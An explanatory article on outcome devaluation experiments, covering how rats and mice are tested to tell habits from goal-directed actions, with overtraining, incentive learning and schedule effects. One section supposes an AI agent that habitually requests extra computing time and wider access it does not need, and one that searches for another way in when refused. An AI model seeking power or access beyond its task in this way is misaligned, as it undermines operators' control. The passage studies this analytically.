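# Outcome Devaluation Experiments and the Persistence of Habits After Their Purpose Lapses

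## Habits, goals and what happens when a purpose lapses

Outcome devaluation is a method in experimental psychology for testing whether an animal or a person performs a learned action for its outcome. The usual subject is a rat in a Skinner box, a small chamber with a lever and a food tray. The rat learns to press the lever for food pellets and practises over many sessions. Then, with the lever unavailable, the experimenter gives it free pellets followed by an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it ill, until it refuses the pellets. When the lever returns, with the pellet dispenser off, some rats press far less than before, while others keep pressing. Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, notes that the rats that keep pressing are working for a pellet they would reject if offered it.

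An animal that keeps working for a devalued food has probably still learned that the food is bad. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training on Sensitivity of Distinct Actions to Reward Devaluation* reports that, after long training, mice kept pressing a lever when the researchers devalued the reward, but their licking and their checking of the food tray still varied with the reward's value.

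The *outcome* is the event that the action produced in training, here the pellet. *Outcome devaluation* means making the outcome worthless or unpleasant after training, without the animal performing the action in the meantime. A *goal-directed action* depends both on what the animal expects it to produce and on how much the animal wants that now. A *habit* is a response that the situation triggers because of past training, regardless of what its outcome is now worth.

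People show the same division. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, imagine a man called Tom who takes a cold beer from the fridge when he gets home from work. If Tom drinks to get drunk, another drink of the same strength will do just as well. If he drinks from habit, he will have the beer even when he is not thirsty and does not want to get drunk, but only at that hour and in that place. Eder and Dignath treat the difference as one of degree, with goal-directed actions tied more closely to the presence of a wanted result and habits to the presence of a familiar setting.

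### Why ordinary performance cannot tell the two apart

On most evenings, Tom would drink the same beer whichever of the two motives he had. Likewise, while the pellets are good, a rat will press the lever and eat what it earns whether it presses because it wants pellets or because it is in the box.

Observing a routine more closely may not reveal whether it is a habit. Smith and Graybiel (2014), in *Investigating habits*, list the usual marks of a well-practised routine, including quicker starts, more uniform movements and fewer hesitations at choice points. They add that these measures cannot distinguish between possible underlying strategies. Goal-directed animals also get faster with practice. Counting training sessions is not enough either, since Bouton describes rats whose pressing was still goal-directed after far more training than other rats, on a different procedure, need to form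 a habit.

Psychologists came to this problem through an older debate about what animals learn. Edward Thorndike, and later Clark Hull, held that an animal learns a *stimulus-response association*, a link between a situation and a movement. A reward that follows the movement strengthens the link, so the animal is more likely to repeat the movement when the situation recurs. In this theory, the reward matters only when the animal receives it. The link contains no representation of the reward, so a later change in the reward's value would not by itself change the animal's behavior.

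Edward Tolman, at Berkeley, thought that a rat in a maze learns what to expect at the end of each path, building up something like a map that it uses according to its needs. Some of the evidence came from a 1929 report by Blodgett, whose rats ran a maze for six days without finding any food and made little apparent progress. On the seventh day they found food at the end, and over the next few days their wrong turns dropped sharply. They had evidently learned a good deal about the maze before they had any reason to use that knowledge.

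Spence and Lippitt, at the University of Iowa, came closer to the modern test. They let rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explore a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. Afterwards they changed what the rats wanted by making some hungry and the others thirsty. On the first trial the hungry rats chose the food arm more often than the water arm, and the thirsty rats did the reverse. Reward during training could hardly have produced this difference, because the only reward was a return to the living cage, which followed a run down either arm.

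The evidence did not fully support either theory. Several later studies failed to repeat another of Tolman's demonstrations, in which rats took a new short cut to food, and some experiments partly supported both theories. Smith and Graybiel describe a plus-shaped maze in which rats start from the south arm and turn right into the east arm for food. The experimenter then starts them from the north arm. A rat that has learned where the food is will now turn left, while one that has learned a movement will turn right again, away from the food. Trained rats often go to the food's location, but overtrained rats, whose training has continued well after their performance levelled off, may repeat the old turn.

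That maze separates two ways of finding the food, but it does not show whether the rat is running *for* the food. *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the maze studies, describes how researchers later added devaluation to test this. It dates the use of devaluation as a test for habit to the 1980s.

### How the devaluation test separates the theories

The test works because it changes the pellet's value without changing the link between the box and pressing the lever. If Thorndike and Hull were right, that link grew strong while the pellets were good. The rat became ill later, after eating pellets without pressing the lever, so the illness could not have weakened the link, and the rat should press as much as before. If Tolman was right, the rat expects the lever to produce a pellet but no longer wants one, so it should press less.

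The comparison is fair only if pressing does not deliver the devalued pellet. If the dispenser were still on, a drop in pressing would fit both theories, because a stimulus-response theorist would also expect a bad result to weaken the link between stimulus and response. *Hierarchical Action Control* (Balleine and Dezfouli, 2019) reports that even heavily trained rats quickly press less once pressing delivers the devalued food.

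Experimenters therefore use an *extinction test*, in which the action produces no outcome. The rat can't gain new experience of the pellet by pressing the lever, so to press less it must combine two things it already knows: that the lever used to give pellets, and that pellets are now disgusting. Unrewarded pressing fades anyway, so experimenters compare these rats with a second group that had the same pellets and the same illness on separate days.

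Adams and Dickinson published the first such result for lever pressing and taste aversion in 1981, according to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. The rats with the devalued pellets pressed less, as Tolman's view predicted. In later work, rats trained for longer kept pressing despite the devaluation, much as Thorndike would have expected. Most researchers now accept that both kinds of control exist. *Actions and Habits* (2018), a chapter on dual-system theory, goes further and treats them as two systems that run in parallel and add together to control the animal's behavior.

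A habit in this sense need not be mindless. According to the chapter, the expected look or taste of the reward may help trigger a habitual response. But the response does not depend on whether the animal still wants the reward and believes that acting will bring it.

### A belief and a desire

*Actions and Habits* sets two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The animal must believe that the action causes the outcome, and it must at present desire the outcome. The two combine in what philosophers call a practical inference: pressing brings pellets, pellets are wanted, so press. Take away either premise and the reason for pressing goes. (The words "belief" and "desire" need not imply anything like human reflection. An experimenter identifies each by the kind of change that alters the behaviour.)

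Outcome devaluation tests the desire. The lever's connection with pellets stays as it was, and the pellets lose their appeal.

A companion procedure, *contingency degradation*, tests the belief that pressing causes pellets to arrive. The pellets keep their value, but the experimenter makes them as likely to arrive when the rat does nothing as when it presses. A rat that presses because of this belief should slow down. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, use a similar name for a harsher procedure, in which responding prevents the reward.

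Researchers can run both tests on the same animals, one after the other. In *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat*, a study of brain circuits, rats learned to press a lever and to push a tilting device. The researchers devalued one outcome and let the rats choose between the two actions in an extinction test. They then retrained the rats, degraded the contingency for only one action, and repeated the choice. With two actions available, a rat that is merely sluggish or queasy will do less of both, while a rat that knows which action leads to which outcome will avoid one and keep doing the other.

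This precaution matters because an animal can press less after devaluation without reasoning from its action to the result. Balleine and colleagues trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in sequence, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. They made one group ill immediately after its single session with the sugar, and a control group ill six hours after, too late to devalue the sugar. In the next day's extinction test, the first group performed the second action less than the controls did, but the first action just as often. In a further experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less.

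Their explanation is that a response close to the food is partly a reaction to signals of food, of the sort Pavlov studied, and such a reaction can weaken without any belief about what the response causes. Under the belief condition in *Actions and Habits*, a drop in responding therefore counts only if it comes about through the learned connection between action and outcome.

The opposite result, in which responding does not fall after devaluation, is called *devaluation insensitivity*. It is evidence of habit, but it is easy to overrate. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that an animal may also fail the test because it is confused or forgetful, or because it cannot combine what it knows about the action with how it now feels about the food. In those cases the animal is still acting for a goal, but doing it badly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues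 (2026) argue that weak devaluation also leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits, since a person who still somewhat likes the reward has reason to keep working for it.

The field has no agreed way to detect a habit directly. Turner and Balleine (2023), in *Stimulus control of habits*, propose one for rats. They trained rats to make two responses for the same food, each with its own signal, and then looked for a combination of responding that did not drop when the food was devalued and signals that each prompted the correct response. The second finding is the important addition, because a rat that kept responding out of confusion would have no particular reason to match its responses to the signals.

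### From pellets to resources

Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe habits as a way of reducing the mental work that goal-directed action requires, and Bouton similarly suggests that they free working memory for other things. The drawback is that a habit can continue after it no longer serves its purpose.

An artificial system can make the same trade-off. An *amortized strategy* is a response that a system learns once and then reuses instead of reasoning afresh each time. The word comes from accounting, where a firm spreads a large initial cost over many years of use. A chess player who worked out a good opening years ago and now plays it without thinking has an amortized strategy, which works well until she meets an opponent against whom it is a mistake.

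These strategies involve *power-seeking*, which means acquiring resources, access or options that would help with many different goals. Money is the obvious human example. For an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision), the equivalents might be computing time, passwords or permission to alter files.

A company might train an agent on long data-processing jobs, many of which fail because memory runs short or a file is off limits. The agent scores better if it begins by requesting extra computing time and wider access, and after thousands of jobs it starts every job with those requests. An agent that worked out each time that extra resources would help would make the same requests, so the two agents' training records would look the same, just as the two rats look the same while the pellets are good.

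The first question is whether the agent would keep gathering resources once they had no use. Suppose the next job fits easily on the machine the agent already has, and the agent has clear information that extra access would contribute nothing. An agent that plans from its current goal should not request more access, but one with an amortized strategy might. An agent that had come to want resources for their own sake, a change called intrinsification, might also request it, so we couldn't tell from persistence alone what caused it.

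It also matters which outcome has lost its value. Eder and Dignath distinguish the immediate result of a habit from the more distant ends it serves. Tom may not care about the taste of his beer but still care about the pleasant evening it is part of. For the imaginary agent, the extra computing time is the immediate outcome and the finished job is the distant one. The computing time can be useless even when the job is as important as ever. A fair test would have to make the extra computing time useless without changing the job, and rule out that the agent was sensibly saving it up for a later job.

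The second question is whether such a routine would make power-seeking more or less dangerous. One worry is that it would be harder to stop. If an agent gathers access because access is useful, its operators can remove the motive by making access unnecessary, but this would not stop a routine that no longer depends on the motive.

But the rigidity of habits also limits them. Bouton reports that habits depend more on their context than goal-directed actions do. If the fridge is empty, the Tom who wants to get drunk will look elsewhere, while the Tom with the habit may just close the door. By the same reasoning, an agent that wants access and is refused may search for another way in, while an agent with only a routine might repeat the request or give up. How reassuring that is depends on whether the routines of AI agents stay as close to their training conditions as those of rats, and the animal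 experiments can't show this.

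## Running an outcome devaluation experiment

An outcome devaluation experiment has four steps. The experimenter trains an action, devalues its outcome away from the lever, tests the action in extinction, and confirms that the outcome lost its value. Skipping a step can make a habit look like a goal-directed action, or the reverse.

Training has to leave the animal willing to press a lever for several minutes without a reward, or there will be nothing to measure in the test. Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992), in *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, first taught thirsty rats where a flavoured drink would appear, with the lever withdrawn. They then let the rats earn the drink by pressing. In the first session of pressing, a drink became available about every two seconds. By the third, the wait was unpredictable and averaged 30 seconds.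 In the fourth and last session, the rats pressed about 300 times in half an hour, and the groups to be compared did not differ reliably. If they had differed, a group that pressed less from the start could have been mistaken for one that was responding to devaluation.

Experimenters devalue the pellets with the lever out of reach, often in another cage. If a rat ate the pellets and fell ill beside the lever, it might come to dislike the lever, or the whole box, as well as the pellets. It would then press less even if it had never learned that pressing produces pellets, and the experimenter would wrongly call its pressing goal-directed.

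The extinction test usually follows the next day if the food was devalued by illness, or immediately if it was devalued by a large meal. The chain-and-lever experiment by Balleine and colleagues shows how a rewarded test could mislead. Illness reduced only the second action of the sequence in extinction. Two days later, the researchers let the rats earn the sugar again, and those whose earlier illness had come right after the sugar soon did less of both actions. A researcher who ran only the rewarded test would have concluded that the first action had depended on the sugar's value all along.

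The last step is to check that the devaluation worked. The experimenter can offer the food freely and measure how much the animal eats (a *consumption test*), or turn the dispenser back on and see whether the animal will still work for the food (a *reacquisition test*). Without this check, an experimenter who gave too little lithium would see the rats keep pressing and report a habit.

### Adams and Dickinson's control group

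Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, gave hungry rats two kinds of food. The rats earned one by pressing a lever and received the other regardless of what they did. In the first experiment, the two foods came on separate days, and in the second, they strictly alternated within each session.

The experimenters then gave the experimental group an aversion to the food they had earned and the control group an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the experimental group pressed less than the control group in the extinction test.

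Balleine and colleagues, who included Dickinson, later described the two groups as paired and unpaired. The paired rats ate the food they had earned (sugar pellets) and became ill from lithium chloride on the same occasion, while the unpaired rats ate the pellets and became ill on different occasions. Over several pairings, the paired rats came to eat fewer pellets than the unpaired rats.

The unpaired group is needed because a poisoned rat could press less for several reasons. A comparison with healthy rats would account for the usual decline in pressing during extinction, but not for the effects of illness, which might leave a rat sluggish or wary of food in general. Adams and Dickinson's control rats had also been ill and also refused a food, but a different one from the experimental rats. If training had left the rats with only a link between the box and the movement of pressing, which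 food they refused should not have affected how much they pressed.

A difference in strength between the two aversions could have skewed the results, because the group with the stronger aversion might have been more put off eating altogether. Adams and Dickinson ran reacquisition tests to rule this out and found the two aversions comparable.

The second experiment also addresses a weakness in the first. When the foods come on separate days, a rat may associate the lever sessions as a whole with the earned food, and find the box less inviting once that food is disgusting. Strict alternation makes this much less likely, because the rat gets both foods in the same box and the same session. The remaining difference is that the rat had to press the lever for the earned food.

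### Illness or a full stomach

A devaluation experiment needs rats to associate an unpleasant event with the flavour of a particular food. Experimenters therefore use lithium chloride, which makes rats ill, rather than something simpler like an electric shock. Garcia (1981) recalls an experiment in which hungry rats ate pellets that differed in size or in taste, and then received either a shock or an illness. After shocks the rats avoided pellets by size but not by taste, and after illness they avoided them by taste but not by size.

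Garcia also found that the illness need not follow the food immediately. This makes the paired group easier to run, but a short delay is not enough to keep a control group unpaired, which is why the chain-and-lever experiment used a six-hour wait.

The other common method is to let the animal eat its fill of the food just before the test. Manusky, Green and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, used this method with mice whose heads were held still, which allows later studies to record from the brain. The mice pressed a lever for a nutritional drink, which was chocolate for some and vanilla for others. Each mouse had 45 minutes of unlimited access to the flavour it had been earning before one test, and to the other flavour before another. The order varied between mice. Each test lasted ten minutes and gave no rewards. Between tests, the mice had a day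 off and then trained until they were back to at least 80% of their usual rate of pressing.

The main weakness of feeding the mouse until it is full is that a full mouse is likely to press less for anything. The test with the other flavour controls for this. The mouse is about equally full in both tests, so if it presses less after eating the earned flavour than after eating the other one, the flavour must be the cause. Taste aversion has a similar problem because illness may reduce all activity for a while, but the experimenter can wait until it passes.

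Satiety wears off, so the same animal can be its own control, as in the mouse study. An aversion lasts longer. The rats in the chain-and-lever experiment were still working less for the sugar three days after their single injection. It is therefore hard to test one animal with the same food in both conditions, but giving the animal two actions avoids this problem. Balleine and colleagues describe a study by Robert Rescorla in which rats earned food pellets with one action and sugar solution with the other. Rescorla made one outcome aversive and let each rat choose between the actions.

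An aversion can also devalue a food more completely than satiety can. A rat that has been sick several times after eating a pellet may refuse it altogether, whereas a mouse that has drunk chocolate for 45 minutes may still drink a little more. If it does, it still has some reason to press for chocolate. Weak devaluation is an even bigger concern in studies of people, because experimenters can't readily make them ill.

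### Why the animal may need to taste the food again

A rat can have an aversion to a food before it discovers that it does. Balleine and colleagues describe how Balleine and Dickinson, in 1991, tested two accounts of how illness changes the value a rat places on sugar. In the first, the taste becomes a signal of illness, so a single effective pairing of sugar with illness should be enough to reduce lever pressing. In the second, the pairing leaves a dormant association, and the rat lowers the value it places on sugar only when it next tastes some and finds it disgusting.

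Balleine and Dickinson trained thirsty rats in a single session to press a lever for sugar solution, then injected them with lithium chloride, which made them ill, either immediately or after a delay. To distinguish between the accounts, they also varied whether the rats tasted the sugar again before the extinction test. Only the rats that were injected immediately and later tasted the sugar again pressed the lever less in the test.

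They called this process *incentive learning*, which means learning what an outcome is worth in one's present state by direct contact with it. It can seriously mislead anyone looking for habits. The rats that had no second taste of the sugar kept pressing for it, though it would have disgusted them, and this would usually count as devaluation insensitivity. But they had earned the sugar in only one session, which is hardly enough to form a habit. They were probably still pressing to get the sugar because they valued it as much as before.

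Incentive learning also applies to thirst and hunger. Lopez and colleagues gave 32 rats the flavoured drink before any training, half of them when thirsty and half when they had plenty of water. All the rats then learned to press for the drink while thirsty. Before the extinction test, half of each group drank as much water as they liked.

Of these rats, which were no longer thirsty, those that had previously had the drink when not thirsty pressed 40% as often as in their last training session. Those that had only had it while thirsty pressed 107% as often. The two groups that were still thirsty pressed 53% and 66% as often. Only the 40% group differed reliably from the rest, so the 107% is best interpreted as no reduction, not as an increase. When pressing produced the drink again, both groups of watered rats pressed less than the thirsty ones, relative to their own training. The drink had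 lost value for all the watered rats, but in extinction only those that had already had it when not thirsty pressed less because of it.

A second experiment, with 36 rats, showed that the effect depended on which drink each action produced. The rats first tasted one drink while thirsty and another while not thirsty, then learned to press a lever for one and pull a chain for the other. When they had plenty of water and could choose between the actions, they cut back on the one that had earned the drink they had tasted while not thirsty, whereas general sluggishness would have reduced both.

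The same holds when value rises. In *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999) trained rats that were not thirsty and then made some of them thirsty. Pressing increased only in rats that had already had the drink while thirsty. In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed Balleine's earlier finding that rats press less for pellets when they are less hungry only if they have eaten the pellets in that condition before.

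Not every experiment has found that a second taste is necessary. In Rescorla's study, the rats had a single pairing and no further contact with the food, yet they still did less of the action that had earned it. Balleine and colleagues think the difference depends on how close the action is to the food. In their boxes, the rats had to push open a panel to reach the food tray. Without a second taste, the rats pushed the panel less but did not press the lever less. Rescorla's boxes had no panel, and when Balleine and others removed the panel from theirs, lever pressing also began to respond directly to changes in hunger.

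*Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, retells a similar experience that Dickinson had on holiday in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine that evening and was sick. The next morning he was thirsty and set off to find more watermelon. He felt no nausea until he was close to the stalls, and he gagged when he put a piece of watermelon in his mouth.

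The post contrasts incentive learning with a 2014 experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge. They taught rats that a spray of unpleasantly salty water would follow when a small stick came out of the wall, and the rats learned to avoid the stick. The researchers then gave them drugs that produce a strong craving for salt. Almost at once the rats ran to the stick and gnawed it, though they had never tasted salt while craving it. According to the post, bodily reactions such as disgust or craving respond to something imminent, and fade if a few steps or seconds come in between. This fits the difference between the panel and the lever, and a 1995 study that Balleine and colleagues describe directly supports the part about distance. In that study, rats performed two actions in sequence for food pellets, and the researchers then fed them their ordinary diet until they were full. The rats did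 less of the second action straight away, but they did less of the first only if they had eaten the pellets again while full. The later chain-and-lever experiments found the same pattern after illness.

Most devaluation procedures already include the extra taste. With several pairings, as in Adams and Dickinson's experiments, the rat tastes the pellet again after its first illness. An animal that fills up on the earned food tastes it while becoming full. The animal can miss the extra taste if the experimenter uses a single pairing, or fills it up on its ordinary diet instead of the earned food. An experimenter who wants to study incentive learning also has to leave the consumption test until the end, because the test gives the animal the taste that the design is meant to withhold.

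An AI agent that keeps requesting access it no longer needs might be acting out of routine, or it might have failed to register that the access is useless, which is a different fault.

### Putting a number on the drop

When the same animal takes both tests, researchers often reduce the result to a ratio. Manusky and colleagues divide the presses in the devalued test by the total for both tests. Suppose a mouse presses 4 times a minute after filling up on the flavour it earns, and 12 times a minute after filling up on the other one. Its ratio is:

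4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25

A mouse that presses 8 times a minute in both tests has a ratio of 8 / (8 + 8) = 0.5, so devaluation made no difference. A ratio of 0 means the mouse stopped pressing for the devalued flavour, and a ratio above 0.5 means it pressed more for the devalued flavour than for the other.

The ratio lets researchers compare animals that press at very different rates. A slow mouse with 2 and 6 presses a minute also scores 0.25. But the ratio doesn't show how much an animal pressed, and it is unstable when the animal pressed very little. If a mouse presses once in the devalued test and three times in the other, one more press in the devalued test moves its ratio from 0.25 to 0.4. With 40 and 120 presses, one more would hardly change it. The raw rates are therefore worth checking too, and Manusky and colleagues also analyse them.

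In a taste aversion study with separate groups, no animal takes both tests, so researchers can't calculate that ratio for each animal. They can instead express each animal's test presses as a percentage of its presses at the end of training, as Lopez and colleagues did.

### When devaluation seems to have no effect

A ratio near 0.5 suggests a habit only if the outcome was worth less to the animal. The mouse study checked this in part by giving eight other mice one flavour for 90 minutes and then offering them both. They drank more of the flavour they had not just had, so mice can tell the flavours apart and tire of one without tiring of the other. This is an indirect check on the main experiment, since the mice that pressed the lever had half as long to fill up.

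Even a successful consumption test does not prove that a persistent action is a habit. *The effect of lesions of the insular cortex on instrumental conditioning* (2000) reports that damage to a part of the rat's brain involved in taste weakened the effect of satiety on the rats' actions, but only in the extinction test. The paper takes this as evidence that the region helps the animal remember what a food is worth. A rat with this damage might refuse the food when it is present but still work for it when it is absent, because the rat has forgotten that it no longer wants the food.

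A study with few animals can easily miss a real drop in pressing. Suppose six rats have an average ratio of 0.40, equivalent to 8 presses a minute when the outcome is devalued and 12 when it is valued, with a standard deviation of 0.15 across rats. The 95% confidence interval for the average then runs from about 0.24 to 0.56. Because this includes 0.5, the experimenter would report no significant effect, even though the rats cut their pressing by a third. With 24 rats and the same average and spread, the interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.46, which excludes 0.5.

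Lopez and colleagues nearly missed an effect because individual rats varied so much in how often they pressed. In their reacquisition test, the watered rats pressed less than the thirsty ones, but the difference in raw rates was not significant. It became significant when the researchers compared each rat's press rate with its own rate during training.

A comparison group that does respond to devaluation helps with both problems. In the mouse study, the mice with more training pressed about equally in the two tests, and the small difference was far from significant (p = 0.63). That result alone could reflect weak devaluation or too few mice. But the mice with less training had the same 45 minutes with the drink and pressed much less in the devalued test, so the procedure could devalue the drink and the test could detect it. Manusky and colleagues also compared the two groups directly and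 found that the effect of devaluation differed between them, which is better evidence than a significant drop in only one group.

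## What makes trained behaviour resist devaluation, and what ends the resistance

The simplest explanation of devaluation insensitivity is that an animal that has pressed a lever often enough keeps pressing it out of habit. Christopher Adams published the classic evidence for this in 1982. He let some rats make 100 rewarded lever presses and others 500, then gave some of each group an aversion to the food and tested all the rats in extinction. Compared with control rats, those with the aversion pressed less if they had made 100 rewarded presses, but there was no detectable difference after 500.

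Psychologists call this the overtraining effect, and Manusky and colleagues found it again in 2026 in their head-fixed mice. All the mice had the same early training and then worked on the same schedule, one group for two days and the other for seven. The seven-day mice ignored devaluation. They also kept pressing in a later test in which every press postponed the next drink, so they got fewer drinks than the two-day mice, which soon pressed less.

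Longer training gives an animal more practice at pressing and more experience of eating the food while hungry. In experiments that changed rats' hunger instead of poisoning their food, overtrained rats were slow to adjust when they were no longer hungry because of this extra eating experience rather than the extra pressing. They adjusted if they had first eaten the pellets enough times when not hungry. Some of what looks like habit after long training may therefore be a well-established but outdated estimate of the food's value.

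Seven days is also a short time for a habit to form. Other rats have trained for months without forming one, so the number of repetitions can't fully explain why habits form.

### Ratio and interval schedules

In 1983 Anthony Dickinson, D. J. Nicholas and Adams showed that the rule connecting presses to pellets matters too. On a *ratio schedule*, the reward depends on how many times the animal presses. Each press might have a one-in-ten chance of producing a pellet. On an *interval schedule*, a pellet becomes available after some time, and the next press collects it. Earlier presses earn nothing.

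Rats trained on a ratio schedule pressed less after devaluation, while rats trained on an interval schedule did not. Dickinson argued that this happened because the two schedules give rats very different evidence about whether pressing more brings more reward.

Suppose that one schedule pays for one press in ten on average, and that the other makes a new pellet available an average of 30 seconds after the last one. If a rat presses at irregular moments, it will earn roughly the following:

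| Presses per minute | Pellets per minute, ratio schedule | Pellets per minute, interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 4.0 | 1.9 |

On the ratio schedule, a rat that doubles its pressing from 20 to 40 a minute gets twice as many pellets. On the interval schedule it gets only about 5% more, because it spends nearly all its time waiting for a pellet to become available, and pressing faster doesn't shorten the wait. Every pellet on the interval schedule still requires a press, but a fast-pressing rat will hardly notice any connection between how much it presses and how much it eats. In Dickinson's theory, the weaker the connection the rat experiences, the more habit controls its pressing and the less its knowledge of the outcome does.

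The theory can also explain the effect of overtraining. Early in training, a rat varies how fast it presses and can compare the results. Later it presses at a steady rate and rarely finds out what happens when it slows down. Even on a ratio schedule, a rat that never varies its pressing can't observe how its rate of pressing affects its rate of reward.

Bouton calls this the dominant idea in the field but points out that surprisingly few experiments have tested whether it explains why habits form during long training. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* (Vandaele, Pribut and Janak, 2017) mentions a rival proposal, that interval schedules favour habits because rewards are less certain and follow lever presses less closely.

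Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, tested whether goal-directed control grows with training and whether the amount of growth depends on how closely the outcome follows the action. They trained one group of rats on fixed ratio schedules, which require the same number of presses each time, and another on random ratio schedules. Early in training, the outcome followed the action more closely in one group than in the other, but goal-directed control was equally strong in both. It also appeared to increase with training, whereas it should decrease if repetition alone makes behaviour habitual.

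### Long training without a habit

Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla found a much-cited exception to the overtraining effect in the 1980s. They trained rats extensively on two actions, each earning a different food, and then made one of the foods aversive. According to Eder and Dignath, the rats cut back on the action that had earned that food.

Dickinson's theory suggests why a second action would help keep lever pressing sensitive to devaluation. While a rat is pulling a chain for sugar, it is not pressing the lever and gets no pellets. It therefore keeps experiencing that pellets stop when it stops pressing, unlike a rat that has only a lever and presses it steadily.

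Colwill and Rescorla's rats did not completely stop performing the devalued action, and some researchers took the remaining responses as a sign of some habit. Eder and Dignath are wary of this interpretation. An animal may keep pressing for a while to find out whether the lever still produces nothing, and the aversion may not have removed all of the food's appeal.

Rats can also remain goal-directed with only one rewarded lever. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, Smeets, Minnaard and colleagues (2022) trained 47 rats to press for a 20% alcohol solution on a random ratio schedule that required three presses on average. They tested the rats after 50 sessions on this schedule and again after at least 100. Before each test, the rats had 45 minutes with either the alcohol or a weak sugar solution. In both tests they pressed less after the alcohol than after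 the sugar solution, and the difference did not change reliably between tests.

A rat that has just drunk alcohol may press less because it is sedated. Smeets and colleagues checked for this after the first 50 sessions by offering alcohol at half the strength, and pressing still fell. This makes sedation a less likely explanation but does not rule it out, since the weaker drink was still alcohol. The group average also hid a good deal of variation, as some rats became less sensitive to devaluation between the two tests and others became more sensitive.

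These rats worked on ratio schedules, so Dickinson's theory can accommodate their behaviour more easily than a theory based on repetition alone. The results in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (Iguchi, Lin and colleagues, 2017) are harder to reconcile with either theory. The researchers trained rats on an interval schedule averaging 60 seconds and devalued the food by letting the rats fill up on it. Devaluation had no detectable effect after 2 or 8 daily sessions, but clearly reduced pressing after 16. The researchers trained the 16-session group for another 15 days, and after 31 sessions the effect was no longer significant.

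Iguchi and colleagues suggest that rats with only 2 sessions of training were insensitive to devaluation because they were still exploring, and had not learned enough about which action produced the food for its value to guide them. Their insensitivity was probably not habit. The researchers also let the rats choose between the familiar lever and one that had never delivered food. Rats with 2 sessions of training did not reliably prefer the familiar lever, while rats with 31 sessions pressed it almost exclusively.

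Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the beginners showed no drop because they were pressing so little to begin with. The 16-session rats pressed more than the beginners when the food was still valuable, but all three groups pressed at similar rates after devaluation.

The result at 31 sessions is also somewhat uncertain, because it came from ten rats that had already been through the tests once, and with a p-value of 0.18 the experiment could have missed a modest devaluation effect. Iguchi and colleagues acknowledge that other laboratories have found sensitivity to devaluation after very little training, and suggest that their albino rats may have been slow learners. Still, their study shows why a single devaluation test early in training is poor evidence of a habit.

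### Cues that start each trial

In most of these experiments the lever is available for the whole session, and no particular cue signals when to press. Everyday habits usually have a more definite trigger, as when getting into a car prompts someone to reach for the seat belt. Vandaele and colleagues gave rats such a trigger by keeping the lever out of reach until it slid visibly and audibly into the box. Five presses earned a reward, and the lever then withdrew for a minute.

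Eleven rats worked in this way for a sugar solution. After five sessions of the five-press task, and again after 15, they pressed no less for the sugar when they had filled up on it than when they had filled up on a starch solution with the same calories. Another ten rats also pressed five times for the sugar, but their lever was always available. They still responded to devaluation after 43 sessions.

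Counting the simpler stages of training, the cued rats had earned up to 360 rewards by the fifth session. That is not unusually few, since Bouton says about as many can produce a habit in rats that press freely on an interval schedule. It is more surprising that the cued rats became insensitive to devaluation on a ratio schedule, which is supposed to protect against habits.

The rats that worked for grain pellets in the cued task gave conflicting results. They pressed less after filling up on pellets, which suggested goal-directed action. But when Vandaele and colleagues later devalued the pellets by illness, the rats pressed as much as their controls, although they ate less of the pellets. The researchers got the second result again in a separate group, with a stronger aversion and after only five sessions, so neither a weak aversion nor the extra training between the tests explains it.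 They suspect that the first result is misleading, because pellets contain more calories than the sugar solution and filling up on them may have reduced the rats' overall hunger.

Bouton's laboratory at the University of Vermont had trouble producing habits with a different cue. Rats could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone, on an interval schedule that also averaged 30 seconds. They learned to press quickly during the tone and hardly at all outside it. The researchers devalued the pellets by illness after 4, 22 or 66 sessions, and in every case the rats pressed less. By 66 sessions they had made about 1,054 rewarded presses, nearly three times the 360 or so that can be enough to form a habit without a tone.

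Because the intervals varied, about half of the tones ended before the rat had earned anything. Bouton and his colleagues suspected that this uncertainty was preventing a habit from forming. They compared rats that could earn at least one pellet during every tone with rats that could earn pellets during only half of the tones, and matched the total number of rewarded presses. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the second group. Later experiments with six-second tones found the same result.

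Bouton explains this in terms of attention. According to an established theory of learning, animals stop attending to a signal once they know exactly what it predicts, but keep attending to one that is only sometimes followed by food. He proposes that animals likewise stop attending to their own behaviour when its result is predictable, so a rat that earns a pellet whenever the tone sounds comes to press automatically. Experiments on signals support the theory, but Bouton infers the rats' loss of attention to their own pressing from the devaluation results.

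The connection between pressing and pellets does not easily explain the tone experiments on its own. Both groups pressed and got pellets during the tone, and pressed little and got none when it was off. All the rats had plenty of evidence that pressing produced pellets, but only those with the more reliable tone formed a habit.

This is compatible with the finding that interval schedules, which also involve uncertainty, favour habits, because the uncertainty is of a different kind. A rat on an ordinary interval schedule is uncertain only about which press will produce a pellet. It can be sure that pellets will come during the session. Bouton's rats with the unreliable tone could not be sure that any would come during a given tone.

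Lever insertion is also an exception to this pattern. When Bouton's laboratory used it instead of the tone, rats formed habits even when only half of the insertions led to a reward. Bouton suggests that lever insertion is more noticeable than a tone, so occasional failures do less to weaken it as a predictor of reward, but he admits he has no complete explanation.

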